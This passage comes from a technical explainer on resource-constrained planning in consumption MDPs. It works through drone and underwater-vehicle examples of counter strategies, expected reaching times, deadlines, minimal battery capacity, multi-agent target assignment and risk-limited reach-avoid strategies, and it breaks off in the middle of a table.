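The algorithm deletes B again, since a vehicle that starts there can never deliver anything. The deletion no longer affects M, because the energy used by the move to the sink already includes what the vehicle needs to survive after the delivery. A vehicle at A can therefore start even with an empty battery.

The construction preserves every mission that the original model allows. If a strategy in the original model stays safe and reaches a target with probability one, the agent must arrive with at least the target's safety level, because otherwise it could still run out of resources. It therefore has enough resources to move to the sink.

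In a valid model every loop consumes some of the resource, so staying in the sink must consume a little, which the sink refills each time. If a target has an infinite safety level, the move from it to the sink must consume more than the capacity, so that the agent can't make that move.

In the earlier headwind example, t had no charger, and the drone needed 15 units to get from t back to r. The move to the sink therefore costs 15, so an attempt needs 5 + max(15, 5) = 20 units at s, and the drone needs 21 at r. The algorithm deletes r if the capacity is 20, but the mission is possible with a capacity of 21. The drone then arrives at s with 20 units and makes one attempt. If it fails, it has 12 units left, so it goes back to r. If it succeeds, it reaches t with 15 units and gets back to r with none left.

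The agent does not have to remember that it made the visit. The engineer can merge the delivery strategy and the strategy that only keeps the agent safe into one set of lists, with delivery entries at charge levels high enough for the delivery and safe actions at lower levels. Before the visit, the agent always has enough charge to use the delivery entries. Afterwards it may have less, but every entry it can use is still safe.

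### Counters instead of large memories

In an MDP without a battery, memoryless strategies are enough for reachability and Büchi objectives. With a battery, they may not be enough, as the patrol drone example shows. The drone's only real choice is at s, and always returning and always attempting both fail.

Randomizing the choice at s would not help either. If the drone makes an attempt with a fixed positive probability at every visit, it has a positive chance of failing twice and then trying a third time with too little charge left. The decision must therefore depend on what has happened since the last recharge.

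The standard way to add memory to a strategy is to use a finite-state machine that reads the run and outputs actions. To track the battery, the machine needs a separate memory state for each charge level, so it grows with the battery's capacity, just as an unfolded MDP does.

Blahoudek and colleagues use a counter strategy instead. It has two parts:

- A counter stores the resource level as a binary number. For a capacity of 1,000,000, this takes 20 bits, like an ordinary integer variable in a program.
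- A table contains the list of entries for each state. The levels in a list divide the range from 0 to the capacity into intervals, and the action is the same throughout each interval.

The table stays small because each round adds at most one entry per state. Counting the initial safe action, a state has at most K + 1 entries, regardless of capacity. For the patrol drone this limit is 15, but s needs only two entries and every other state needs one.

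FiMDP, the software for consumption MDPs, implements the table and the counter strategy as separate objects. The solver computes the table, and the user then creates the strategy from it by supplying the starting resource level and state. At each step, the program looks up the next action, and the user or a simulator enters the resulting state so that the program can update the counter.

The 2020 paper states that a strategy generally has to keep track of the resource level. If the guarantee is the only aim, a strategy can track less than that. For example, the patrol drone could make an attempt whenever it has come straight from a charger and return to r otherwise. It always has 19 units when it tries, so it never runs out, and it gets another try after each recharge.

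The same idea works in every consumption MDP where the algorithm finds a solution. From each remaining charger, the agent follows a fixed lucky route to a target. As soon as a random outcome takes it off the route, it uses a memoryless safe strategy to reach a remaining charger and starts again. It only has to remember which route it is on and how far along it is, and each route has at most K moves.

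The counter does have a practical advantage. With 11 units left after its first failure, the drone with a counter tries again at once, while the simpler drone flies back to recharge. This raises the probability of success per charge from 1/2 to 3/4. A counter also lets the agent use whatever charge it has at the start.

*Taming Infinity one Chunk at a Time* (Ajdarów, Main and colleagues, 2025) studies strategies based on intervals of a counter in another model, one-counter MDPs, where each move raises or lowers the counter by one or leaves it unchanged. The paper shows that an interval strategy can be exponentially smaller than an equivalent finite-state machine, much as in consumption MDPs.

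In their setting, however, the aim is to reach a goal with a high enough probability, which makes intervals harder to use. If the counter has no upper limit, there may be no interval strategy that achieves the best possible probability, although some come arbitrarily close.

Ajdarów and colleagues prove that even checking a given interval strategy is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a given number, a problem for which they knew of no polynomial-time algorithm. The square roots arise because the exact probabilities matter. Computing a probability-one guarantee for a consumption MDP avoids this difficulty because the algorithm only adds and compares whole numbers.

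### The theorem and its conditions

For a finite consumption MDP with a set of targets and either the Büchi or the reachability objective, an algorithm computes, for every state, the minimal level from which some strategy is safe on every run and meets the objective with probability one. It also computes a single counter strategy that does this from every state with a finite minimal level, starting with that level or more. The running time and the size of the strategy are both polynomial in the length of the input, even when the costs and the capacity are written in digits.

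The polynomial bound follows from the three stages. The algorithm makes at most |R| + 1 passes, plus possibly one more for the sink. Each pass computes the safety levels and then runs at most about K rounds, each of which goes once through the actions and their outcomes.

The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The agent knows which state it is in and either measures its resource level or computes it from the costs.
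- The model lists every possible outcome of every action, and the outcomes have fixed positive probabilities.
- There is one resource, and a reload state refills it completely.
- Every loop of moves uses some of the resource.

Blahoudek and colleagues state their 2020 theorem for all consumption MDPs but prove it only under the last condition, to keep the presentation simple. The condition matters most in the first step of the repeated-attempt argument.

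## Making the strategy reach its goal soon

A strategy that reaches its goal with probability one may still take a very long time. If half of the patrol drone's attempts succeed, it reaches the target from the junction in fewer than five steps on average. If only one attempt in 100 succeeds, the same strategy takes about 400 steps.

### Expected reaching time

The expected reaching time of a strategy is the average number of steps it needs to reach a target. Blahoudek and colleagues define it as

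1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + 3 · P(3) + …

where P(i) is the probability that a run stays safe and first reaches a target after exactly i steps. The formula is only useful for strategies that reach a target with probability one. Runs that never arrive add nothing to the sum, so a strategy that arrives after one step with probability 1/100 and otherwise never arrives would score an excellent 0.01.

Without a battery, the drone at s needs 4 steps on average. With a battery, every trip back to the charger adds 2 steps. Each full charge allows two attempts, and the probability that both fail is 1/4, so the average number of trips is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. The expected reaching time from s with 19 units is therefore 4 + 2/3 steps. The simpler drone that recharges after every failure averages one trip and 6 steps.

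The formula counts every step equally, even if a step at the charger takes an hour and the others take a minute. With those durations, the two drones differ by about 40 minutes, because one averages two thirds of a recharge more than the other. To measure time in minutes, an engineer has to give each step its real duration.

The basic algorithm's strategies always have a finite expected reaching time, because every full charge gives the agent at least a fixed chance of success. But that chance can be tiny. Suppose the agent needs k lucky moves in a row, each with probability 1/2, and starts again after any failure. It takes 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2 moves on average, which is 2,046 for ten lucky moves and more than two million for twenty.

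### Two correct strategies

In an example by Blahoudek and colleagues, a vehicle with a capacity of 3 units has two ways to get from its starting place x to the goal g, which has a charger. The place names differ from the paper's to avoid confusion with the patrol drone example.

| From | Move | Cost | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | reliable route | 1 | y |
| y | continue | 1 | g |
| x | gamble | 2 | z with probability 1/10, c with probability 9/10 |
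| z | continue | 0 | g |
| c (charger) | leave | 1 | x |

The reliable route takes 2 steps. Each try at the gamble also takes 2 steps, but nine times out of ten it only brings the vehicle back to x with a recharged battery, so reaching g takes ten tries on average, or 20 steps. Both strategies are safe and reach g with probability one, and both need 2 units at x.

The basic algorithm, which Blahoudek and colleagues introduced in 2020, may return either of them. It compares actions by their safe value, which is the amount of resource the agent needs to have some chance of reaching the target and to survive every other outcome. The reliable route has a safe value of 1 + 1 = 2. For the gamble, the outcome that gives a chance of reaching the target is z, where the vehicle needs nothing more. The vehicle can also safely arrive at c empty, so the gamble's safe value is 2 + 0 = 2. The algorithm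 breaks the tie at random.

This calculation treats probabilities of 1/10 and 9/10 the same, so the algorithm cannot distinguish a route that is likely to succeed from one that is unlikely to.

### Breaking ties in favour of the likelier outcome

The goal-leaning rule changes only how the algorithm breaks ties:

1. For each action, find the outcome that gives the lowest hope value. If several outcomes share the lowest value, take the most probable one.
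2. Record the probability of that outcome.
3. Among the actions with the lowest safe value, pick the one with the highest recorded probability.

In the example, the recorded probability is 1 for the reliable route and 1/10 for the gamble, so the vehicle takes the reliable route. The proofs still apply because they hold no matter how the algorithm breaks ties.

The rule has no effect when there is no tie. Suppose the gamble uses 1 unit instead of 2. Its safe value is then 1, lower than the reliable route's 2, so the algorithm picks the gamble at every level of 1 unit or more. Even with a full battery, the vehicle takes 20 steps on average to save a unit it does not need.

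A vehicle that starts at x with 1 unit cannot take the reliable route, so switching to that route permanently does not work either. Under the best strategy, the vehicle takes the reliable route when it has 2 or more units and gambles when it has 1.

### Ignoring rare outcomes at first

The threshold rule finds this strategy. The user chooses a probability θ, and the algorithm runs its rounds twice:

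1. In the first run, it may hope only for outcomes with a probability of at least θ. An action without any such outcome gets an infinite safe value. The algorithm also uses the goal-leaning rule for ties.
2. When the needs stop changing, it continues from them with θ = 0, so that it may again hope for any outcome.

Rare outcomes still count for survival in both runs. The threshold affects only which lucky outcomes the plan may rely on.

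For the cheaper gamble and θ = 0.2, the first run looks like this:

| Round | Need at y | Need at z | Need at x | Need at c | New entry at x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | ∞ | from 2 units: reliable route |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | from 1 unit: gamble |

In round 2, the algorithm cannot use z as the hoped-for outcome, because its probability is only 0.1. It could use c, but the need there is still infinite, so only the reliable route gets an entry. In round 3, the algorithm finds that a vehicle with a full battery at c can return to x and take the reliable route. From round 4 on, the gamble is a useful way to reach the charger, which it does with probability 0.9.

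A vehicle that starts at x with 2 units now needs 2 steps. With 1 unit, it tries the unreliable route, which reaches g in 2 steps with probability 0.1. Otherwise it recharges, returns to x and takes the reliable route, for a total of 4 steps. It therefore needs 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.8 steps on average.

The second run changes nothing in this example, but it can be essential for the patrol drone. If attempts succeed once in 100 tries and θ is 0.2, the first run excludes t as a hoped-for outcome. Every other state then keeps an infinite need, and the mission looks impossible. The second run restores the usual needs and strategy. Because it happens before the algorithm deletes any chargers, the threshold never makes the agent lose a charger or a level from which it could have succeeded.

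### Where the rules still choose wrongly

Blahoudek and colleagues give a counterexample in which every action uses 1 unit of the resource. At the start, action a leads with equal probability to one of two places, both one step from the target, so a always reaches it in 2 steps. Action b leads to one of these places with a higher probability than a does, but it can also fail. Under both rules, the agent picks b for every value of θ, although b takes 2 2/3 steps on average.

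For example, these averages arise if b succeeds with probability 3/4 and otherwise leads to a charger, from which the agent returns to the start. Every try then takes 2 steps, and the agent needs 4/3 tries on average. The rule compares 3/4 with 1/2 because it uses the probability of only one useful outcome of each action, even though the probabilities of a's two useful outcomes add up to 1.

A different rule could solve this case by adding up the chances of all useful outcomes. But Blahoudek and colleagues acknowledge that no rule can always find the fastest strategy without using the actual averages. They designed the two rules to be simple and to work well where undesired events are rare.

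Blahoudek and colleagues advise setting θ above the probability of the most common rare events in the model, and suggest that software could derive a suitable value from it. But a threshold that is too high can make the agent slower. Suppose the patrol drone also has a reliable detour from s to t that takes 12 steps and uses 15 units. With θ = 0.6, the algorithm cannot plan on an attempt succeeding, so it finds the detour first and then the return to r. The second run cannot add the attempt, because the attempt needs 10 units and the need at s has already fallen to 2. The drone therefore takes 12 steps instead of 4 2/3. With θ = 0.5 or less, the drone makes attempts as before.

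If the battery has few levels, an engineer can avoid such guesswork by unfolding the MDP. Let E(x) be the lowest expected reaching time from a pair x of place and resource level. It is 0 at the targets, and elsewhere

E(x) = 1 + the lowest average of E over the next pairs

where the minimum is over the actions from which the agent can still meet the guarantee. Standard tools solve these equations. On a 20 by 20 grid with a capacity of 200, there are at most 400 × 201 = 80,400 pairs, which is not many for a modern model checker. The two rules are most valuable for models with much larger capacities.

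### Two tests with an underwater vehicle

In their 2021 journal paper, Blahoudek and colleagues tested the rules on the underwater vehicle that can move weakly or strongly. The vehicle had to reach, with probability one, the only target on a 20 by 20 grid with one charger. They simulated each of four strategies 10,000 times and counted the steps to the target.

| Strategy | Average steps |
|---|---|
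| Basic algorithm, ties broken at random | over 200 |
| Goal-leaning rule | 51.27 |
| Goal-leaning rule, θ = 0.3 | 19.53 |
| Goal-leaning rule, θ = 0.5 | 15.00 |

In 10,000 runs with the basic strategy, the vehicle never reached the target within 200 steps. If its chance of doing so had been 0.03% or more, at least one run would have succeeded with a probability of about 95% or more. The true chance is therefore probably below 0.03%, even though the strategy provably reaches the target eventually with probability one.

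The goal-leaning rule alone made a large difference, but its strategy still relied on rare events in some places. A threshold of 0.3 removed most of these cases, and with 0.5 the vehicle used strong moves almost exclusively. Strong moves are reliable, so the average of 15.00 probably means the vehicle took the same 15 steps in nearly every run, using more energy.

In a separate test in the FiMDP paper, Blahoudek and colleagues again used one charger and one target, and the vehicle had to reach the target with enough energy to return to the charger. They simulated three strategies 10,000 times each and stopped a run after 10,000 steps.

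| Strategy | Average steps |
|---|---|
| Basic algorithm | never arrived |
| Goal-leaning rule | 124 |
| Goal-leaning rule, θ = 0.1 | 62 |

The basic strategy did not reach the target once in 100 million simulated steps. Blahoudek and colleagues explain that its chance of reaching the target between two visits to the charger was too small. The goal-leaning strategy headed for the target almost everywhere. It picked a wrong action at only one place, halfway between the charger and the target, but this doubled the average time. The threshold corrected the error.

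The goal-leaning rule without a threshold averaged 51 steps in one test and 124 in the other, so the tasks were not equally hard and averages can't be compared between the tests. Within each test, the ranking is clear. Neither test includes the fastest possible strategy, so the results show how much the rules improve on the basic algorithm but not how much faster a strategy could be. Both tests use the same kind of map, and Blahoudek and colleagues warn that a threshold that works well there may not work well elsewhere.

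### Deadlines

An average does not tell an engineer how likely the agent is to be late. For the patrol drone at s with 19 units, successful attempts can end after 1, 4, 9, 12, 17, 20 or 25 steps, and so on, which gives these chances:

| Steps allowed | 1 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 17 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arriving in time | 1/2 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 15/16 | 31/32 | 63/64 | 127/128 |

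The drone arrives after 4 2/3 steps on average, but the engineer has to allow 25 steps for a 99% chance of arrival. If only one attempt in 100 succeeds, the engineer has to allow 1,833 steps for the same chance.

No strategy can guarantee meeting a deadline with probability one here, because the drone can fail any number of times in a row. Missing a deadline, like running out of charge, happens after finitely many steps, so a strategy meets a deadline with probability one only if it meets it on every run.

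This changes if the drone can take the reliable detour of 12 steps. The detour is slower on average than repeated attempts, but it always meets a deadline of 12 steps, while repeated attempts miss it with probability 1/16. The drone can also make up to two attempts and, if both fail, recharge and take the detour. It then arrives within 20 steps on every run and after 6.5 steps on average. This strategy has to remember more than the resource level, because at s with 19 units the drone makes an attempt before the two failures but takes the detour after them.

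Researchers have studied several versions of the deadline problem for ordinary MDPs:

- *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (2016) considers the highest probability of reaching a goal within n steps. A computer can work backwards from the deadline. With no steps left, the probability is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. With one more step left, it is the best average over the next states.
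- *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (2014) covers costs as well as steps. It asks whether some strategy reaches the target within a budget with at least a required probability, such as 0.85.
- Ummels and Baier (2013), in *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models*, fix the probability and look for the smallest bound that suffices. The 25 steps for a 99% chance are such a quantile for one particular strategy.

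Ummels and Baier answer the question in polynomial time when the agent must arrive within the bound with probability one or with some positive probability. For required probabilities in between, their algorithm takes exponential time. The answer then also depends on the exact probabilities in the model, which removes the main advantage of the probability-one guarantee.

The model checker Storm can answer such questions. The classical method records the elapsed time or the cost so far in the states, so the model grows with the bound. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes an alternative that analyses a much smaller model many times. For an agent with a rechargeable battery, an engineer can record the battery level in the states and treat the number of steps as a cost.

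### A bound for every window of steps

Some missions need a firm limit on how long the agent performs badly, rather than on when it reaches the target. In May 2026, Gaba published algorithms for such guarantees, based on a window mean payoff. Every move earns a payoff, which may be negative. A window opens at each step and closes as soon as the average payoff since then reaches a given threshold. In the strictest version, every window must close within ℓ steps.

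Suppose the patrol drone can send its data only from a charger, and the operator wants to hear from it regularly. A move that ends at a charger earns 10 points and every other move loses 1, and the threshold is 0. A window then closes when the drone next arrives at a charger, provided this takes at most 11 steps. What the drone can do depends on ℓ:

- If ℓ is 8, it can make two attempts per charge. The longest gap occurs when both fail, and it lasts exactly 8 steps from r back to r.
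- If ℓ is 5, 6 or 7, it can make one attempt per charge, because one failure means a gap of 5 steps.
- If ℓ is 4, it can't make any attempts. It can meet the window bound by flying back and forth between r and s, and it can patrol t if it ignores the bound, but it can't do both.

Gaba gives a two-state example of the same conflict, with windows of two steps and a threshold of 0. From either state, one strategy keeps every window closed on every run and another visits the target state infinitely often, but no strategy does both. For example, suppose waiting outside the target earns 0, entering the target loses 1, and the agent must then leave immediately for a payoff of 0. An agent that starts at the target can leave and wait forever without loss. But each time it returns, it loses 1 and earns nothing on the next move, so the window that began with the loss is still open after two steps. Checking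 that each requirement can be met separately therefore doesn't show that one strategy can meet both.

Gaba's algorithm for combining a sure window bound with an almost-sure Büchi objective resembles the deletion of chargers:

1. Find the states from which some strategy keeps every window closed in time on every run and has a positive chance of reaching the target.
2. Keep only those states from which the agent can stay among them on every run.
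3. Repeat with the remaining states until nothing changes.

In an MDP with n states, the agent can then reach the target with positive probability within nℓ steps. If it fails, it waits until all windows have closed, which takes at most ℓ steps, and starts again. Each attempt succeeds with at least some fixed positive probability, so the coin argument applies. The algorithm runs in polynomial time if ℓ is measured by its value rather than its number of digits. Gaba's model has no battery, so the engineer would first have to unfold the resource levels.

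Another example by Gaba shows what the agent can do when the requirements conflict. Finitely many windows may close late, but every window after them must close within two steps. The agent can wait where it is for an acceptable payoff or try to reach a better place. Each failed try leaves a window open too long. To reach the better place with probability one, the agent has to keep trying until it succeeds, but if every try fails, infinitely many windows stay open too long. That run has probability zero, but a sure requirement must hold on it too.

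The agent can instead try N times and then wait forever. Every run then meets the window bound, and a large enough N brings the probability of success as close to one as the engineer likes. If each try succeeds with probability 1/2, ten tries give 1,023/1,024. In an ordinary MDP, an agent that can succeed with every probability below one can also succeed with probability one. This therefore need not be true when there is a sure requirement, one that every run must meet, such as the window bound.

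### Testing a strategy for slowness

A reviewer should test the exact table that will run on the agent, because the basic algorithm breaks ties at random and may produce a fast table on one run and a slow one on another. Fixing the table turns the unfolded MDP into a Markov chain, a model with random transitions but no choices. The expected reaching time can then be found by solving a system of linear equations. Ummels and Baier also show that quantiles are easier to compute for Markov chains than for MDPs, in time that grows polynomially with the sizes of the numbers in the model.

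If the chain is too large, the reviewer can use FiMDP's simulator, which takes a strategy, a starting state and a starting level and produces runs of a chosen length. Blahoudek and colleagues note that users can also add their own strategies, so a reviewer could compare the computed strategy with a simple one written by hand.

Simulated runs should continue at least until the mission's deadline, and the reviewer should report how many failed to reach the goal. Averaging only the successful runs would hide these failures. If a strategy reached the goal after 10 steps in one run out of 100 and did not reach it in the other 99, its average would be 10 steps.

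The time to reach the goal also depends on the starting battery level. The vehicle in the threshold example needs 2 steps from level 2 but 3.8 from level 1, and a test that always starts with a full battery would miss this difference. For a patrol, the reviewer should also measure the time between visits. The patrol drone leaves t with a full battery and takes one step to s, so it returns to t after 5 2/3 steps on average.

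Finally, the reviewer should repeat the test with less favourable probabilities, because the speed, unlike the guarantee, depends on their exact values. If the drone's attempts succeed with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2, its expected reaching time rises from 4 2/3 to about 12.6 steps.

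## What to do when no strategy exists

If the algorithm returns an infinite level for the agent's starting state, no strategy guarantees the mission's success. The engineer then has to change the battery, the map or the mission, or accept a probability of success below one. The infinite level doesn't show which change would help, but the algorithm is fast enough that the engineer can test changes by rerunning it on altered models.

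### Finding the cause

| Change to the model | Cause if the mission becomes possible |
|---|---|
| Raise the capacity | The battery is too small |
| Make every place a charger | Chargers are missing |
| Remove one outcome of an action | That outcome traps the agent |
| Ask for less, such as one visit instead of endless visits | The mission demands too much |

The engineer can try these changes in order. If the model has n states and no action uses more than C units, a capacity of 2nC is high enough for the first test. With favorable outcomes, the agent needs at most n moves to get from one charger to the next or to a target, and it needs at most n more to reach a charger if something goes wrong on the way. For the patrol drone, 2nC is 2 × 5 × 5 = 50. If 50 units were not enough, a larger battery would not help.

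If every place is a charger and the capacity stays high, the battery no longer matters, and the result is the same as that of the classical test for an MDP without a battery. The earlier drone that hovers in front of an occupied charger fails the capacity test but passes this one, because it needs somewhere to land rather than a bigger battery.

If the mission is still impossible, the cause is in the map or the mission. Suppose an attempt by the patrol drone can also end in a yard with no way out. If the patrol becomes possible when the engineer removes this outcome from the model, the yard is the trap. The real drone can still end up there, so a strategy computed without that outcome guarantees nothing until someone opens a way out. The mission itself can also be too demanding, as it was for the earlier vehicle that could deliver to M once but could not return from charger B to patrol M.

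Often more than one remedy works. The drone that faced a headwind at the target could have succeeded with either a capacity of 21 instead of 20 or a charger at the target.

### The least sufficient capacity

Batteries can make up as much as half the weight of a small drone (Cubuktepe, Blahoudek and Topcu, 2021, *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Multi-Agent Minimal-Capacity Planning*), so an engineer will want the smallest one that works. If a capacity is sufficient, every larger one is too, because the agent can ignore the surplus. The engineer can therefore find the smallest by binary search, starting with a capacity that works and repeatedly testing a value near the middle of the remaining range.

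| Capacity tested | Patrol possible? | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | yes | 1 to 20 |
| 10 | no | 11 to 20 |
| 15 | yes | 11 to 15 |
| 12 | yes | 11 to 12 |
| 11 | yes | 11 |

The smallest capacity that works is 11, because the drone uses 1 unit to fly from r to s and needs 10 there for an attempt. Each test halves the range, so a search among a million capacities takes about 20 tests. FiMDP stores the capacity separately from the model, so the user can compare capacities without rebuilding the model.

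A drone with the least capacity may be slow. With 11 units, it can make one attempt per charge and takes 6 steps on average to get from s to t. Each further attempt per charge requires 8 more units. With 19 units, the drone can make two attempts and the average falls to 4 2/3 steps. With 27, it can make three and the average falls to 4 2/7. Any capacity from 12 to 18 units adds weight without saving time.

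### What the deletions show at capacity 10

At a capacity of 10, the drone can still fly back and forth between r and s forever. The safety calculation keeps both chargers, since the drone needs only 3 units to get from either of them to the next. The calculation for the patrol deletes both:

| Pass | Chargers that count | r | s | t | u | v | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r, t | ∞ | 10 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | r |
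| 2 | t | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | t |
| 3 | none | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | |

In the first pass, an attempt needs 10 units at s, so the drone would have to leave r with 11. This is more than its capacity, so the algorithm replaces the 11 with infinity and deletes r. In the second pass, t is the only charger left. Any attempt can fail, so no strategy guarantees that the drone gets back to t before its battery is empty, and the algorithm deletes t too.

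The first pass is the most informative, because later deletions may only be consequences of earlier ones. An engineer who records the numbers before the algorithm replaces them with infinity can see that the number for r was one unit over the limit. In larger models, such a number is only a hint, because a bigger battery may also make other routes possible.

### Adding a charger

The engineer could install a charger at v, on the detour, instead of fitting a bigger battery. A drone at u then needs 1 unit instead of 5 to reach a charger. An attempt at s therefore needs 5 + 1 = 6 units, and the drone has to leave r with 7. The patrol is now possible at a capacity of 10, with minimal levels of 2 at s, 1 at u and 0 at the chargers.

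The minimum capacity falls from 11 to 7. With a capacity of 7, a drone that fails an attempt recharges at v and reaches s with 5 units, one too few for another attempt, so it flies to r first. With a capacity of 8, it reaches s with 6 units and can try again immediately. The extra unit cuts the average time from s to t from 6 steps to 4.

The same calculation for the other sites gives:

| Extra charger at | Least capacity | Capacity for trying again without flying to r |
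|---|---|---|
| none | 11 | no finite capacity |
| s | 8 | 8 |
| v | 7 | 8 |
| u | 6 | 8 |

The charger at u allows the smallest battery, but with an 8-unit battery all three sites are equally fast. An engineer can place a single charger by testing every site. This becomes impractical with several chargers, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 sites out of 100.

### Dividing the targets among several agents

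A single agent may need a large battery because its targets are far apart. Cubuktepe and colleagues aim to divide the targets among a team of identical agents that do not affect each other, so that the agents can use the smallest possible battery. Every target must still receive infinitely many visits from some agent with probability one.

A joint model of a team of three vehicles on a 20 by 20 grid would have to cover 64 million combinations of positions. Cubuktepe and colleagues avoid this by computing the least capacity needed for each leg separately, where a leg is a trip between two targets or between a target and an agent's starting place. They assume that every target has a charger, so an agent begins each leg with a full battery and a round trip requires only the capacity of its most demanding leg.

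Suppose drones start at P and Q, the targets are A, B and C, and each leg needs the same capacity in both directions:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 4 | 9 |
| B | 4 | | 6 |
| C | 9 | 6 | |
| P | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Q | 12 | 11 | 10 |

With a capacity of 6, a drone can fly between A and B and between B and C. The three targets then form a strongly connected group, meaning a drone can get from any of them to any other. The drone at P can reach A, so it can patrol all three targets while the other drone stays idle. With a capacity of 5, neither drone can reach C, so the least capacity is 6. If both drones had to take at least one target, the answer would be 10, because the drone at Q needs a capacity of at least 10 to reach any target.

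To test a capacity c in general, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Keep only the legs that need at most c.
2. Split the targets into the largest possible strongly connected groups.
3. Try to match every group with a different agent that can get from its starting place to the group and back.

The capacity is sufficient if every group gets an agent. Raising c can merge groups but never splits them, and a merged group can keep any agent that was matched with one of its parts. So if one capacity works, every larger one does too, and binary search therefore applies here as well.

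Every step takes polynomial time. Seven targets and three agents give 84 legs, and the algorithm finds the capacity for each leg by binary search over the single-agent problem. Standard methods find the groups and the matching quickly, and the final search among 84 values takes about seven tests.

Minimizing the patrol time would be much harder. A tour's time is the sum of the times of its legs, so even with one agent the problem includes the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Minimizing the most demanding leg is also NP-hard if the agent has to pass each target exactly once. Cubuktepe and colleagues avoid this difficulty because their agents may pass the same target several times.

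Engineers can add some requirements of their own, such as giving certain targets to the same agent. Cubuktepe and colleagues suggest doing this by setting the capacities of the legs between those targets to zero. The agent still has to fly these legs, so the computed capacity can be too low. It is safer to raise c until the real legs put the targets in one group.

### What a smaller battery costs in time

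In the earlier test with three underwater vehicles and seven targets, leaving one vehicle idle cut the required capacity from 54 to 15. Blahoudek and colleagues simulated this two-vehicle arrangement 10,000 times, and the vehicles took 32.3 steps on average to visit all the targets. They expected that using all three might be faster but didn't report a time for it, so this test doesn't show whether the smaller battery makes the mission slower, or by how much.

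A similar test by Cubuktepe and colleagues, also with three vehicles and seven targets, used a 16 by 16 grid and compared their method with an algorithm that minimizes the mission time and gives every vehicle some targets.

| Method | Capacity needed | Average steps to visit all targets |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest battery | 7 | 49 |
| Shortest mission | 24 | 32 |

The battery is 71% smaller, but the vehicles take 53% more steps. This comparison might understate or overstate the benefit of the trade-off because the faster algorithm ignores capacity. Another division might be nearly as fast with fewer than 24 units of capacity.

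In these experiments, computing the capacities of the legs took up most of the running time, and this time grew with the square of the number of targets. For larger problems, Cubuktepe and colleagues replaced the exact capacities with estimates based on distance, which let them assign hundreds of targets quickly. An estimate that is too high only makes the battery larger than necessary, but the guarantee no longer holds if an estimate is too low.

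### Keeping the battery safe and maximizing the chance of success

Sometimes no change to the equipment can guarantee success. Suppose each attempt by the patrol drone ends at t with probability 0.5, at u with probability 0.4 and in a closed yard with probability 0.1. The yard has a charger, so the drone can survive there forever, but it can never leave. If the mission is a single delivery to t and the drone keeps trying while its charge allows, it eventually ends at t or in the yard. It succeeds with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 5/6, which is the highest probability possible.

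Fu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative controller synthesis for consumption Markov decision processes*, study this compromise in general. Among strategies that never exhaust the resource, they look for one with the highest probability of reaching the target once or infinitely often. They prove that finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, using the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit.

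A small example shows the connection. A drone on a one-way route has 10 units to spare and passes three side trips, each of which may find the target:

| Side trip | Units used | Chance of finding the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.4 |

The first trip has the best chance of success, both overall and per unit of energy, but it leaves only 4 units, too few for another trip. The other two together use exactly 10 units, and at least one of them succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. With 30 side trips, there would be about a billion combinations. The algorithm for a probability-one guarantee doesn't have to compare them, because it only checks whether the agent has some chance of success on each charge and can try again.

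Fu and colleagues solve the problem by unfolding the resource levels. They developed pruning and state-merging techniques to shrink the unfolded model. In tests on electric vehicle routing and a Mars helicopter, these made the method usable for considerably larger problems.

If the battery's capacity is too small, even the best safe strategy may have no chance of reaching the goal. With a capacity of 10, the patrol drone always arrives at s from r with 9 units, too few for a safe attempt, so its highest safe probability of reaching t is zero. If it started at s with 10 units, it could make one attempt, and the probability would be 1/2.

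### Accepting some risk of failure

An operator may prefer a small risk of losing the drone to no deliveries at all. This can be treated as a *reach-avoid* problem, in which the aim is to maximize the probability of reaching a goal while keeping the probability of ever entering a forbidden state within a limit. For a battery, an engineer can include the battery level in each state and make exhaustion the forbidden state. Fu and colleagues studied this problem with a limit of zero.

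Suppose the patrol drone has a capacity of 10 and the operator accepts a 10% risk of exhaustion for a single delivery. An attempt at s with 9 units succeeds with probability 1/2. If it fails, the drone returns to s with 1 unit and is stranded. If the drone makes the attempt with some fixed probability, however small, on each visit to s, the total risk is still 1/2 because it keeps returning to s and eventually makes the attempt.

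The solution is to randomize only once. On its first visit, the drone makes the attempt with probability 0.2, and otherwise it never does. Overall, it delivers with probability 0.1 and gets stranded with probability 0.1, which is exactly the limit.

Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach—Avoid Problems*, show that the difference in success probability can be nearly 1. In their example, an agent can wait or try. For one choice of numbers, each try succeeds with probability 0.099, fails fatally with probability 0.001 and otherwise changes nothing. An agent that keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability 0.99 and fails with probability 0.01. If the risk limit is 0.0099, a strategy with fixed probabilities in each state can never try, so it never succeeds. A strategy that decides at random at the start, with probability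 0.99 to keep trying and otherwise to wait forever, stays within the limit and succeeds with probability 0.98.

Their method finds the best strategy with a linear program. Its variables describe the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state taking each action. The agent never leaves a goal or forbidden state once it enters one, so the long-run share of time at the goal equals the probability of reaching it. The method uses the solution to build two strategies that choose actions with fixed probabilities, and a rule for switching once, at random, from one to the other. Omidi and colleagues prove that this combination is optimal whenever at least one strategy can respect the risk limit.

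The test case is a ship that sails down a river to a port in random wind. The ship must avoid an island and the banks, and it can anchor permanently in shallow water.

| Required probability of safety | Reaches the port | Stays at anchor | Hits the island or a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
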